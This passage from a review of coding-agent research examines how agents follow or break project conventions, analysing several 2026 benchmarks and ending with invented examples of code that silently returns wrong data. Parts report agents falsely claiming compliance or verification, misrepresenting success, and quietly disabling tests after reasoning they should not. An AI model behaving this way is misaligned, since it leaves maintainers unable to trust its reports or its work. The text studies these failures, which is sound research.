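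Matching the nearest code is usually sensible, but it becomes a problem when a team has adopted a new convention in its newer modules and not yet converted the old ones. An agent that extends an old module will probably write more code in the old style, and the tests will pass whichever style it uses.

The agents were less predictable when the task files did not all follow the same convention. They adopted the alternative in 21% of runs when one of the three task files used it and in 49% when two did. Which files used it sometimes mattered more than how many did. GPT-6 Sol never wrote string identifiers when the "create" and "update" files had them, but did so in all 15 runs when the "update" and "list" files had them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the alternative spelling of field names in 11 of 15 runs when only the "list" file used it, but in none when only the other two files did.

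The new endpoint and "list" both read data, while "create" and "update" write it, so the agents may have copied the file that looked most like the new one. This explanation is a guess, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no clear effect of this kind on identifiers.

### Recognising that the new code is a case of it

A failed search probably doesn't explain the Tiktoken patch, because the task text mentioned the recovery and the agent kept it intact while adding a new branch to the same feature. The agent may not have considered whether the new branch could receive the same malformed text. Or the wording of the task may have misled it, because an instruction to preserve the recovery for ordinary calls can be read as implying that chunked calls don't need it.

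The `LOG_WARNING()` patches from FrontierCode look similar, because Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for only the first line of a longer warning. In both cases the agent had the rule but applied it to only part of the code the rule covered.

These are individual patches, and nobody seems to have measured how often agents fail in this way. The usage drop in *ContextBench* may include some such failures, but it measures lost code of every kind and does not count broken conventions separately.

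### Following it against habits from training

A common explanation for broken conventions is that models write what they saw most often in training. In an example from *ContextCov* (2026), the style guide for the VS Code editor asks for `event => {...}`, without brackets around a single parameter, but an agent writes `(event) => {...}`. The paper suggests that the agent "may have learned this pattern from its pretraining data", where the brackets are common. This is plausible, but an agent could also produce the same line by copying a nearby file that breaks the guide.

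Zhu and colleagues tested the explanation by first removing all six endpoints, so that the agents had no relevant examples to follow. The agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. They returned identifiers as numbers, for example, and wrote field names as `project_id` rather than `projectId`. All four models shared all these defaults, although they come from two companies.

Then the researchers put the endpoints back, with every file using the opposite of the default. The agents followed the files in 359 of 360 runs. So the agents have very uniform habits, but they almost always dropped them when the existing examples consistently differed. Results were similar in four real open-source projects. Agents followed the local pattern in all 945 working patches whose error handling could be classified, and in 355 of 417 (85%) for the way an endpoint wraps its response.

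Habit might still decide which style agents follow when the existing code is mixed. If so, agents should adopt a minority style more readily when it matches their default. One of the six choices allows a rough check. By default, the agents look up a label in a dictionary rather than write a chain of `if` statements. When only one task file used the dictionary, they used it in 27 of 60 runs. They also followed the single example in 27 of 60 runs for error handling, where it went against their default. The two choices differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak, but it shows no sign that habit made a difference.

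These experiments don't establish how agents' habits affect whether they follow conventions that the neighbouring code doesn't show. For example, no function in Jinja shows that a patch needs a changelog entry. The extra type checks in the stdlib function might come from a habit of validating every input, or from the project's general guide. The prompt in the controlled experiments also told the agents to follow existing code, an instruction many users won't think to include.

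Some trained preferences seem to override explicit rules. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* reports that GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule in their instructions more often when the rule conflicted with security or privacy. Training probably gives models much stronger preferences about security and privacy than about how to spell a field name.

Training may also affect which source an agent follows. Many repositories have a context file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which gives agents instructions about the project and can go out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects where this file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` in the file and logging in every module. Across 160 runs, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed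 the file. Each pair of conventions was also tested the other way around, so a general preference for one of them, such as logging, can't explain the result.

Xu and Wu think the agents favour the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. That training protects against malicious text hidden in files and web pages. The explanation fits the results, though the experiment didn't vary the training. If it is right, following instructions can lead an agent to break a project's real convention.

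### Reporting the departure

If an agent departs from a convention and its final message doesn't mention this, it may not have noticed, or it may have noticed and left it out. The maintainer can't tell which from the message, though a record of the agent's work might show it. A false claim of compliance is different because somebody can check it. Such a claim isn't necessarily a deliberate lie, since an agent that never ran a check can still report that everything is finished.

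In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs, while Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, did so in 2 of 80. In 60 runs, Codex followed the outdated file, broke the code's conventions and passed the tests without mentioning the conflict. In the other 20, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

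Codex CLI can find conflicts when told to look. It reported them in all 80 runs where the researchers added an instruction to follow the code and point out each inconsistency. Its final messages in the silent runs don't show whether it had noticed the conflicts. Claude Code often followed the outdated file even when it reported the conflict. In the 79 runs where it did report it, 86.2% of its choices still followed that file, although the report would at least let the maintainer know.

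The largest source of evidence from ordinary work is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. The sessions came from two collections of logs that developers had made public, covering September 2024 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out episodes where the agent went against what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer visibly objected or corrected the agent. In a second pass, the model discarded claims that the quoted messages didn't support, which cut 29,896 episodes to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

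GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode, sometimes with more than one label. Most often, the agent broke an explicit constraint from the developer (38.33% of episodes). The next most common problems were that it misread what the developer wanted (26.95%) and that it reported its own work inaccurately (22.58%). On a sample of 100 episodes, these labels agreed with the experts' in 84% of cases.

The 38.33% is a share of the episodes where something went wrong, not of all sessions. The constraints also include much more than coding conventions, such as requests not to ask for confirmation or not to mark a task as done without approval. Because every episode needs an objection, the study leaves out the silent departures that matter most here, which the developer never noticed or quietly fixed.

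The researchers also used the model to label the causes of broken constraints, but these labels are less certain because they matched the experts' only 72% of the time. The model attributed 4.91% of the broken constraints to a default behaviour overriding the developer's stated preference, and 73.68% to a general failure to follow instructions, the label used when the log showed no more specific reason. Training habits could explain some of the failures in this general category, but the logs contain no evidence of this.

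False claims of compliance are easier to find because there is a statement to check. In 27.56% of the episodes with an inaccurate report, the agent had also broken an explicit constraint. These made up about 6% of all episodes, or roughly 1,000. Typically, the agent said it had met a condition when the conversation showed that it hadn't. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in about 3% and only after the developer objected in 91%. Problems of all kinds became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports grew as a share of the remaining problems.

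There is less evidence that agents notice a breach and hide it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. It also describes agents that reasoned they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

The reason for an agent's false report is usually unclear. In one episode from Tang and colleagues, a developer asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were complete and that it had verified them by running the code. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got the database error `no such column: extra_ips`, because the code relied on a column that the database didn't have. The log doesn't show whether the agent had run the wrong check or none at all.

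## Benchmarks that check design rules as well as tests

To count broken conventions, a benchmark needs a way to decide whether a rule applies to each patch and whether the patch follows it. Four benchmarks from 2026 do this in different ways. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SWE-Shield, described in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, by collecting rules from past code reviews and having language models judge patches against them. *SWE-Gate* also starts from code reviews but turns each request into an executable test. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, wrote small coding tasks and programs that search the finished code for signs of poor structure. (They are not the Zhu and colleagues who tested mixed conventions.) Dang and colleagues, who found that agents seldom look for a project's written policies, built SWE-CC, which has a checking program for each of 823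 such policies.

| Benchmark | Source of the rules | Checker | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-Shield | Code reviews in the same project | Three language models, by majority vote | 495 issues, 1,787 constraints | 36% to 43% of patches break at least one constraint |
| *SWE-Gate* | Code reviews in other projects | Runnable tests | 303 tasks | 34% of working repairs break the rule that the agent was given |
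| Zhu and colleagues, Needle in the Repo | General design principles | Programs that search the source text | 21 tasks | 27% of working edits fail the structural check |
| Dang and colleagues, SWE-CC | Contributor documentation | Programs that read the patch, the commits and the agent's log | 500 tasks, 823 policies | Agents break 43% of the policies that apply |

These percentages can't show which kind of rule is hardest because they have different denominators. The first is a share of all patches, including those that fail the tests. The next two are shares of only the patches that work, and the last is a share of individual policies.

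### Language models as judges

The rules in SWE-Shield come from maintainers' past discussions, in which a reviewer might have asked a contributor to catch a narrower error or reuse an existing function. A language model reads each discussion six comments at a time and picks out the suggestions and the reasons for them. It then compares the code before and after each comment to see whether the contributor adopted the suggestion. It merges similar suggestions into a design constraint, which describes a problem, one or more accepted solutions and when each solution applies.

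This produced 10,885 constraints. Yu and colleagues had two experts check a sample of 374, and the experts judged 90.4% valid. Annotators then reviewed 2,458 proposed links between constraints and issues and kept 1,787. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and cover six projects, with Django the largest.

For each patch and constraint, three language models vote on whether the patch satisfies the constraint, violates it, or does something to which the constraint doesn't apply. "Satisfied" and "violated" need two votes, and anything else counts as neutral. Let Aᵢ be the set of constraints that apply to the patch for issue i. Each patch then falls into one of three groups:

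- It is satisfied if Aᵢ is not empty and the patch meets every constraint in it.
- It is violated if the patch breaks at least one constraint in Aᵢ.
- It is neutral if Aᵢ is empty.

The satisfaction, violation and neutral rates are the shares of issues in each group, so they add up to 100%. An issue counts as a violation if the patch breaks even one constraint, however many others it satisfies. A patch with four applicable constraints and a 90% chance of meeting each has a 34% chance of breaking at least one. The issues have 3.6 constraints on average, so agents could follow most individual constraints and still have a violation rate near 40%.

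These are the results, all as percentages of issues:

| Tasks | Agent software and model | Passed tests | Satisfied | Violated | Neutral | Passed and satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 41.5 | 39.9 | 18.6 | 4.7 |
| Pro | SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 18.2 | 40.7 | 43.1 | 16.2 | 7.5 |
| Pro | SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30.4 | 39.1 | 41.1 | 19.8 | 13.8 |
| Pro | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7 | 50.2 | 37.2 | 12.7 | 22.5 |
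| Verified | Lingxi v1.5, Kimi K2 | 70.3 | 32.6 | 43.4 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Verified | Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 30.0 |
| Verified | Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0 | 42.8 | 36.2 | 21.0 | 34.6 |

The paper's "P&V" column includes neutral patches, so it overstates the share of patches that passed the tests and violated a constraint. For Live-SWE-agent, 42.39% of patches passed the tests without satisfying their constraints, and 14.81% failed the tests without satisfying them. These add up to 57.20%, which is exactly the violation rate plus the neutral rate. The share of issues where Live-SWE-agent's patch passed and broke a constraint must therefore lie between 21.4% and 36.2%, or 28% to 47% of its passing patches.

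The paper has other slips. GPT-5's satisfaction and violation rates seem to be swapped, because the patches that satisfied their constraints, passing and failing together, add up to 41.1%, not 39.1%. The text mentions violation rates of up to 45.85%, but the highest in the table is 43.39%. It also says that fewer than half of resolved issues satisfy their constraints, which isn't true of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Pro tasks (22.53 out of 42.69, or 53%). These slips don't change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

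Yu and colleagues' main claim is that whether a patch passes the tests is almost unrelated to whether it follows the constraints. They measured the association with Cramér's V, after removing neutral patches. For a table with two rows and two columns, V = √(χ²/n), where n is the number of patches and χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if the two outcomes were unrelated. V ranges from 0, meaning no association, to 1, meaning that either outcome fully determines the other. On the Pro tasks, V was 0.000 for Kimi K2, 0.037 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.038 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.050 for GPT-5. On the Verified tasks, it was 0.042 for the Sonar agent, 0.069 for Live-SWE-agent and 0.116 for Lingxi. No association was significant at the usual 5% level.

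Passing the tests and satisfying the design constraints are related, but only very weakly. On the Verified tasks, passing patches from all three agents satisfied their constraints more often than failing ones did, by 6 to 13 percentage points if neutral patches count as not satisfying them. Random errors by the judges would also tend to push V towards zero, making any real association look weaker than it is.

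### Two violations that tests could have caught

In one of the paper's main examples, a Django database query returned duplicates. This can happen when a query joins two tables. For example, a blog post with two matching tags can come back twice. The first patch added `distinct()`, which removes repeated rows from the result. Django accepted the patch because it passed the tests, then reverted it after developers found that it didn't handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL.

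The issue stayed open for nearly ten years. Reviewers of a later pull request compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`, which only checks whether a matching row exists and so doesn't create the duplicates. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro used `distinct()` again and passed every test.

The other example is Django's `lock()` function, which tries to lock a file. If another program already holds the lock, Python raises a `BlockingIOError`, which is one kind of `OSError`. In simplified form, the code that Django wanted is:

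```python
try:
    fcntl.flock(f, flags)
    return True
except BlockingIOError:
    return False
```

The agent caught every `OSError` instead, so its version also returns `False` for other problems, such as a disk that doesn't support locking. The calling code would then treat the file as busy and might retry forever.

A test could catch the faults in both patches, by running on PostgreSQL or by simulating a different error, so they are at least as much untested bugs as broken design rules. Yu and colleagues tried to exclude constraints that merely describe a bug, but the reviewers often prefer one design because another will fail somewhere. The violation rate therefore mixes design faults with untested bugs, and the paper gives no figures to separate them.

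### How reliable the judges are

Yu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for their judges. The first is that at least two of the three models agreed in 95.25% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at least two of three judges picking among three labels at random would agree 78% of the time.

The second is a comparison with people. Two experts assessed the judges' verdicts on 318 patches, and the paper reports 80.8% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

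κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If people and models use all three labels equally often, pₑ is one third and κ is (0.808 − 0.333)/0.667, or 0.71. Other patterns of labels can raise κ only to about 0.72, so the two reported figures can't both describe the same three-way verdicts. One of them may measure something else, such as agreement between the two experts.

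If the 80.8% figure is right, about one verdict in five differs from a person's. The direction of the errors matters because a single false "violated" verdict puts a patch in the violated group. If the judges wrongly failed 5% of the constraints that a patch meets, a faultless patch with four constraints would have a 19% chance of counting as a violation. The paper doesn't report how the errors divide between false violations and missed ones.

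Yu and colleagues also report no human baseline. They acknowledge that some developer-approved patches break the constraints too, but they don't say how many. Maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches, so correcting for the human failure rate could change the results here substantially.

Language models may be more reliable judges of other questions. In Liu and colleagues' study of large company changes, people agreed with 95.2% of a model's verdicts on product requirements. But it is usually easier to decide whether a feature exists than whether a patch respects the reasoning in an old review discussion. The other three benchmarks don't use model judges to score patches. Dang and colleagues rejected model judges because the same run could get a different score the second time, and because one model's score would depend on another model's verdict.

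### Turning a reviewer's request into a test

*SWE-Gate* keeps only code reviewers' requests that a test can check, which makes its verdicts repeatable. A language model extracts the requests from merged pull requests in established Python projects, and a rule-based filter removes those that are only about formatting, naming or documentation. An agent then looks for a place in another project where a similar bug and request would make sense. It adds the bug to the code and writes two hidden tests, one for the repair and one for the request.

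For example, one task concerns a function that saves a table of data to a file. The bug is that the function silently accepts types of data it can't save. The functional test checks that it now raises an error, and the constraint test checks that the error names the unsupported type. The difference looks roughly like this:

```python
raise NotImplementedError("Unsupported data type")       # passes only the functional test
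raise NotImplementedError(f"Unsupported type: {dtype}")  # passes both
```

Every task comes with two reference repairs like these. One must pass the functional test and fail the constraint test, and the other must pass both. This shows that the rule adds a requirement to the bug report and that an agent can satisfy both. Researchers also inspected every task that passed the automatic checks.

Four models attempted all 303 tasks twice, once without seeing the rule and once with the rule in the prompt. The counts without the rule below follow from the published percentages:

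| Model | Working repairs, rule not shown | Of these, broke the rule | Working repairs, rule shown | Of these, broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 229 | 104 (45%) | 227 | 67 (30%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 217 | 107 (49%) | 187 | 67 (36%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 212 | 97 (46%) | 202 | 72 (36%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 38 (79%) | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| Total | 706 | 346 (49%) | 644 | 221 (34%) |

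The 34% figure is stronger evidence that agents fail to follow rules than anything in SWE-Shield's main results, because the agent was given the rule, a working solution existed, and the result came from a test rather than an opinion. Tests can still be wrong, but anyone can read and rerun them.

The 49% is harder to interpret. The rule came from a different project, so the code around the bug may not show it, and an agent that writes a plain error message hasn't necessarily ignored a local convention. The benchmark's builders also kept only tasks where a natural repair breaks the rule, which makes violations more common than they would be in a random sample of bug fixes. Each model had only one attempt per task in each condition.

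Most of the rules concern behaviour, because tests can observe it. Tests like these would seldom detect whether a repair put code in the requested module, or called an existing helper instead of using new code that gives the same answer. The largest category, covering half the tasks, is about errors, such as which kind to raise and what message to give. Nearly as many tasks involve data types, metadata or schemas. When shown the rule, the three stronger models followed it in 61% to 68% of their working repairs on these data tasks.

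### Searching the code for poor structure

To test for these faults, Zhu and colleagues wrote 21 small C++ projects, each built around one design problem, such as reusing existing code or keeping modules independent. The agent receives an ordinary request that doesn't mention the design problem. Hidden tests then check the behaviour, and a separate program checks the structure.

In the first task, a project uses a small function, `add`, that adds two integers. Over three steps, the agent has to make it work for two kinds of decimal number and then for very large integers. Most models wrote a separate copy for each type:

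```cpp
int    add(int a, int b)       { return a + b; }
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }
// and the same again for float and long long
```

C++ calls these copies overloads. A template does the same job with one general definition, from which the compiler makes a version for each type:

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

Both pass all the tests. The structural check looks for a general definition, such as a template, and allows at most one overload for a specific type, so it rejects the first version. Anyone who later needs another type would have to add another copy to that version, whereas the template already covers it.

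That preference is sensible, but it isn't an obvious rule. Four one-line functions are easy to read, and the template can behave worse for types nobody mentioned. If a caller adds two `char` values of 100, the overloads return 200, because C++ converts small integers to `int` first. The template converts the result back to `char`, which gives −56 on most desktop computers. A maintainer could reasonably choose either version. The rule here comes from the benchmark's builders, not from a maintained project.

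The researchers tested 23 combinations of model and setup on 21 tasks, giving 483 results. Of these, 36.2% passed both the tests and the structural check. Another 13.3% (64 results) passed the tests but failed on structure, 31.5% failed only the tests, 10.4% failed both and 8.7% didn't compile. The best two combinations, agents running GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, each solved 12 tasks.

The low overall score mostly doesn't measure design, because half of all results failed the tests or didn't compile. The agents could read files but not run anything, whereas a normal coding agent would compile its code and fix many of these errors. Of the 239 results that passed the tests, 64 (27%) had a structural fault, which is a more relevant measure of design.

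Even this rests on very few tasks. According to the paper's text, 48 of the 64 faults came from three tasks, with 17 from the `add` task alone. But the paper's table lists only 32 faults in total, with 13 for `add` and none for the second task, for which the text reports 16. The text's counts fit the total of 64 better, but the disagreement makes any result for an individual task uncertain.

The setups did worst on tasks about dependencies between modules, succeeding in 2 of 46 attempts (4.3%), and on tasks about dividing responsibilities between components (15.2%). They did best on tasks about which component should own and manage some data (58.7%). They solved 53.5% of single-step tasks but only 20.6% of multi-step ones. The comparisons between design problems are tentative because each problem had only two or three tasks, and each setup tried each task once.

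The structural checks are also fairly crude. In one task, the agent must add a shorter way to type a search filter to a project that already has code to validate filters. The check for a duplicate validator searches for text such as `std::stoi`, a standard function that turns text into a number. An agent could use that function for a harmless reason and fail, or copy the validation under different names and pass. Zhu and colleagues tried their checks on good solutions, bad ones and near misses. This should catch the worst of these problems, but it can't cover everything an agent might write.

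*SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses programs to check structure, but its tasks are based on real improvements that maintainers had merged. In each of the 188 tasks, agents must tidy existing Python code without changing what it does, and the benchmark scores the results against 92 general rules. One rule limits a function's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it, to 10. No agent kept the original behaviour in more than 70.0% of its valid outputs.

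On the 14 rules about program logic, agents improved the code by 0.0 to 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the human changes. Even the human improvement averages only about a fifth of one rule per task. Some agents beat the human changes in areas such as error handling and library use. The comparison with people is useful, but following general rules is weak evidence that an agent follows the conventions of a particular project.

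### Written policies, and how few of them concern design

The policies in SWE-CC belong to particular projects. Dang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read the contributor documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and split it into 1,759 single obligations. They dropped those that were only recommendations or left no evidence to inspect, and kept 823. The same model then wrote a short checking program for each of these.

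Each program first checks whether the policy applies to what the agent did, and then whether the agent followed it. Django, for example, requires the first line of a commit message (the note that describes a saved change) to use the past tense and end with a full stop. The program checks for the full stop and for a verb that ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms. Its results matched a human reader's on 99.6% of 3,661 commits.

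Design policies are harder to check this way. For example, scikit-learn's estimator classes must inherit from a shared base class. The program that checks this rule treats any new class with a `fit` method as an estimator, which will sometimes be wrong. The researchers label 529 of the 823 checks as approximate in this sense. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the programs and accepted an estimated 87.2%. Most errors came from programs that applied a policy too widely. When the researchers used only the 294 exact checks, no score moved by more than 4.7 points, so the approximate checks don't explain the main result.

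Four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) worked with two kinds of agent software on 500 tasks each. The agents had to prepare a whole contribution, including code, commits and a pull request description. The prompt gave them links to the project's policies and told them to read these first. They searched for the policies in 28.9% of runs, but the searches often failed, and they obtained some policy text in only 12.6% of runs. They broke 43.1% of the applicable policies that programs could check.

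It would be a mistake to read that as 43.1% of design rules. This table averages the two kinds of agent software and shows how the violations divide. The last column gives the results when the researchers put all the policies in a local file:

| Type of policy | Share of all violations | Broken with links only | Broken with policies in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI, such as disclosing it | 39% | 82% | 71% |
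| Pull request text and release notes | 19% | 62% | 45% |
| Commits | 10% | 38% | 11% |
| Language and framework style | 12% | 16% | 15% |
| Tests | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Documentation | 6% | 38% | 38% |
| Code quality | 6% | 59% | 45% |
| Special procedures, such as retiring a feature | under 1% | 28% | 28% |

The first column is an estimate from the published rates and counts. The first three types, which concern how to submit work rather than how to write code, account for about 68% of all violations. Breaking the rules on AI use is by far the most common violation. These rules matter to maintainers, but some of the checks require a human to certify that they have read the change, which an agent working alone can't honestly do.

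Language style and code quality are the policy types closest to the conventions discussed here. Together they make up about 18% of the violations, and agents broke roughly 21% of the policies of these two types that the programs could check. Some of these policies concern matters such as line formatting, while others affect how the code fits together. The programs could check only 27% of the code quality policies that applied, because many need a type checker or a full test run. The 59% in the table therefore describes a small and possibly unusual part of that category.

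The tasks also limit the evidence. They are all bug fixes, and 304 of the 823 policies, including most of those on special procedures, never applied in any of the 8,000 runs. SWE-CC is good evidence that agents neglect a project's paperwork, but much weaker evidence about how well they would add a large feature to its architecture.

### What changes when agents are given the rules

Three of these benchmarks also tested whether agents do better when they are given the rules, which helps to show whether agents don't know a rule or know it and fail to apply it. If agents broke rules only because they didn't know them, showing them the relevant rule should remove nearly all the violations.

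Showing agents the design rules reduced violations in all three studies, but never eliminated most of them. In *SWE-Gate*, the share of working repairs that broke the rule fell from 49% to 34%. In the study by Dang and colleagues, compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points on average, but agents still broke about a third of the applicable policies. Yu and colleagues gave agents the constraints for an issue and asked them to revise their first patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.9% to 35.3%. The study had no comparison group that revised its patches without seeing the constraints, so part of this small gain may come from having a second try.

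Some of the remaining failures occur because the model never reads the policies, not because it misunderstands them. In one of the two kinds of agent software that Dang and colleagues used, Kimi K2.5 opened the policy file in only 42.6% of runs and improved by one point. GPT-5.6 Luna opened it every time in the same software and improved by nearly 16 points, but it still broke 32% of the policies.

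Showing agents the rule can also lead to fewer working repairs. In SWE-Gate, these fell from 706 to 644, with most of the loss in the two smaller GPT models. GPT-5.5 lost only two. Test scores also fell in SWE-Shield for every model except GPT-5. In SWE-CC they hardly changed, probably because most of the improvement was in commit messages and pull request descriptions, which can't break the code. Changing how the code works is riskier, and a weaker model may drop part of the repair while trying to satisfy the extra requirement. However, SWE-Gate has only one run per condition, so some of the difference could be chance.

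Giving agents the rules in a file helped much more with some kinds of rule than others. Violations of commit policies fell from 38% to 11%. A rule such as "end the first line with a full stop" applies in one known place and is quick to follow. Style violations barely changed, probably because agents already followed most of those rules without the file.

Rules that apply in several places seem much harder for agents to follow. In one SWE-Shield case, the agent had a constraint to reuse a project's existing minimum and maximum functions. It did so in one branch of the code but kept its own version as a fallback in another. The Tiktoken patch failed in the same way when it left the recovery from malformed text out of its new branch. *SWE-Gate* has a category for rules that extend a repair beyond the reported case. With the rule in the prompt, GPT-5.5 followed 63% of these in its working repairs,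 compared with 82% of the rules about telling a missing value from an empty one.

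## How wrong assumptions about data go unnoticed

Code written with a wrong assumption about its data may crash on the real data, or it may keep running and give wrong answers. The outcome depends on which assumption is wrong and how the code reads the data.

### Names, types and meanings

| What is wrong | Example | The program usually stops if | The program usually carries on if |
|---|---|---|---|
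| Name | `age` instead of `AGE_YRS` | it insists on finding the field | it fills in a default value or hides the error |
| Type or format | A date stored as text, compared with a date object | it does arithmetic or sorts | it tests whether two values are equal, as a join does |
| Meaning | An order's number instead of its price | the database has a rule that forbids the value | there is no such rule |

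A wrong field or column name is easy to write, because few people would guess that a column is called `AGE_YRS`. It is also the easiest of these errors to catch. A Python program that looks up a missing field with `row["age"]` stops with an error that names the field, and most databases reject a query for a column they don't have. The developer who got the message `no such column: extra_ips` hit this kind of error. An agent that sees such a message can look up the right name and try again.

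Some tools are more forgiving. In JavaScript, reading a missing field gives `undefined`, and adding a number to that gives `NaN` ("not a number") without stopping the program. SQLite, a small database that many applications include, is stranger still. With its default settings, it treats a name in double quotes as ordinary text if no column has that name. It also counts text that isn't a number as 0 when it takes an average, so this query returns 0 for a table full of customers whose ages are in `AGE_YRS`:

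```sql
SELECT AVG("age") FROM customers;
```

With types, the operation matters more than the tool. Python refuses to say whether a piece of text comes before a date, but it will say whether the two are equal:

```python
"2025-07-01" <  date(2025, 7, 1)    # stops with a TypeError
"2025-07-01" == date(2025, 7, 1)    # False
```

Python code that sorts a mixture of text dates and date objects will crash, but code that looks for matches between them will find none. A join combines rows from two tables when they share a value, so it can come back empty for the same reason. pandas, the most widely used Python library for tables, normally raises an error when code tries to join a text column to a pandas date column. But if both columns are stored as general Python objects, the join may run and return an empty table.

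Code that assumes the wrong date format can fail on some days and not others. Suppose the data puts the day first but the code expects the month first. The code would read 03/04/2025 as 4 March instead of 3 April. In an ordinary year, it would stop on the 221 dates after the 12th of the month, because no month has a number above 12. Another 12 dates, such as 5 May, read the same either way, so a test that uses only 5 May would pass. The code would misread the remaining 132 as other valid dates. A job that processes each day's date would run from the 1st to the 12th, nearly always with the wrong date, and crash on the 13th.

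Errors of meaning are the hardest to catch because the name and the type are both right. One such error is a wrong unit, as in the shop that stores prices in cents while its code expects euros. A program can also use the wrong key, the value that identifies a record. Different systems in one company may give the same customer different identifiers, and Ahmed (2026) points out in *Beyond Document Retrieval* that a query using the wrong one can be valid but return an empty or incorrect result. A program can also search for a value that the data never contains, such as region "SW" in a table that uses "Southwest".

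A database can catch a wrong assumption about which values a column contains if somebody has specified the allowed values. PostgreSQL, for example, stops with an error if a column has a fixed list of values and a query searches for one that isn't on it. If the column holds ordinary text, a search for a wrong value such as "SW" succeeds and finds nothing. Lists of allowed values don't help with units, because 1250 is a valid price in either euros or cents.

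Some of these errors are also easier to avoid than others. The first line of a data file shows the column names, and the next few lines usually show the types and formats. The agent has to look at a whole column to learn which values it contains. Units and definitions may not be in the file at all.

### An average age of zero

The following example is invented. A shop has three customers aged 30, 40 and 50, and its data calls the field `AGE_YRS`:

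```python
rows = [{"AGE_YRS": 30}, {"AGE_YRS": 40}, {"AGE_YRS": 50}]
```

An agent that hasn't looked at the data writes a function for the average age:

```python
def average_age(rows):
    ages = [row.get("age", 0) for row in rows]
    return sum(ages) / len(ages)
```

No row has a field called `age`, so `row.get` returns 0 for all three customers, and the function reports an average age of 0 instead of 40. If the agent had written `row["age"]`, the program would have stopped at the first customer.

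Then the agent writes a test:

```python
def test_average_age():
    rows = [{"age": 30}, {"age": 40}, {"age": 50}]
    assert average_age(rows) == 40
```

The test passes because the fixture repeats the code's mistake, a wrong field name. The calculation it checks is correct. The test would also pass with `row["age"]`, which crashes on real data instead of silently returning 0. Adding more customers to the fixture wouldn't expose the mistake, and a code coverage report would show 100%.

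Agents can hide the missing field in other ways that look just as careful. The code can check whether the column exists and use 0 if it doesn't, or it can put the calculation inside `try` and return 0 from the `except` branch. Programmers call this defensive code, and it is often right, since some customers may never have given their age and one blank shouldn't stop a monthly report. But `.get("age", 0)` returns 0 both when one row lacks the field and when the field doesn't exist in any row. Zero is also a poor default for an average even when the field name is right, because it counts a customer of unknown age as 0 years old.

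An average age of 0 at least looks wrong. Suppose instead that the shop has merged three customers' records from two older systems, and only the first record uses `AGE_YRS` while the other two use `age`. The function now calculates (0 + 40 + 50)/3 and returns 30, which looks plausible. If the code skipped missing values instead of replacing them with 0, it would return 45, which looks just as plausible.

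### Two files that share the wrong name

In a larger program, one file often fetches the data and another uses it. Splitting the invented example in this way makes the error harder to find:

```python
# customers.py
def get_field(request, rows):
    name = request["field"]
    return [{name: row.get(name, 0)} for row in rows]

# report.py
def age_report(ask):
    customers = ask({"field": "age"})
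    return sum(c["age"] for c in customers) / len(customers)
```

`report.py` asks for a field by name, and `customers.py` looks it up. Each file has its own test, with a stand-in for the other file:

```python
# A made-up request stands in for report.py
def test_get_field():
    assert get_field({"field": "age"}, [{"age": 30}]) == [{"age": 30}]

# A mock stands in for customers.py
def test_age_report():
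    ask = Mock(return_value=[{"age": 30}, {"age": 40}, {"age": 50}])
    assert age_report(ask) == 40
```

Both tests pass, and the report for the real customers is 0 again. This time `report.py` uses the strict form, `c["age"]`, which would crash if the field were missing. It doesn't crash because `customers.py` has already built new records with an `age` field set to 0. Anyone who looks only at the records passed between the two files will see the expected format.

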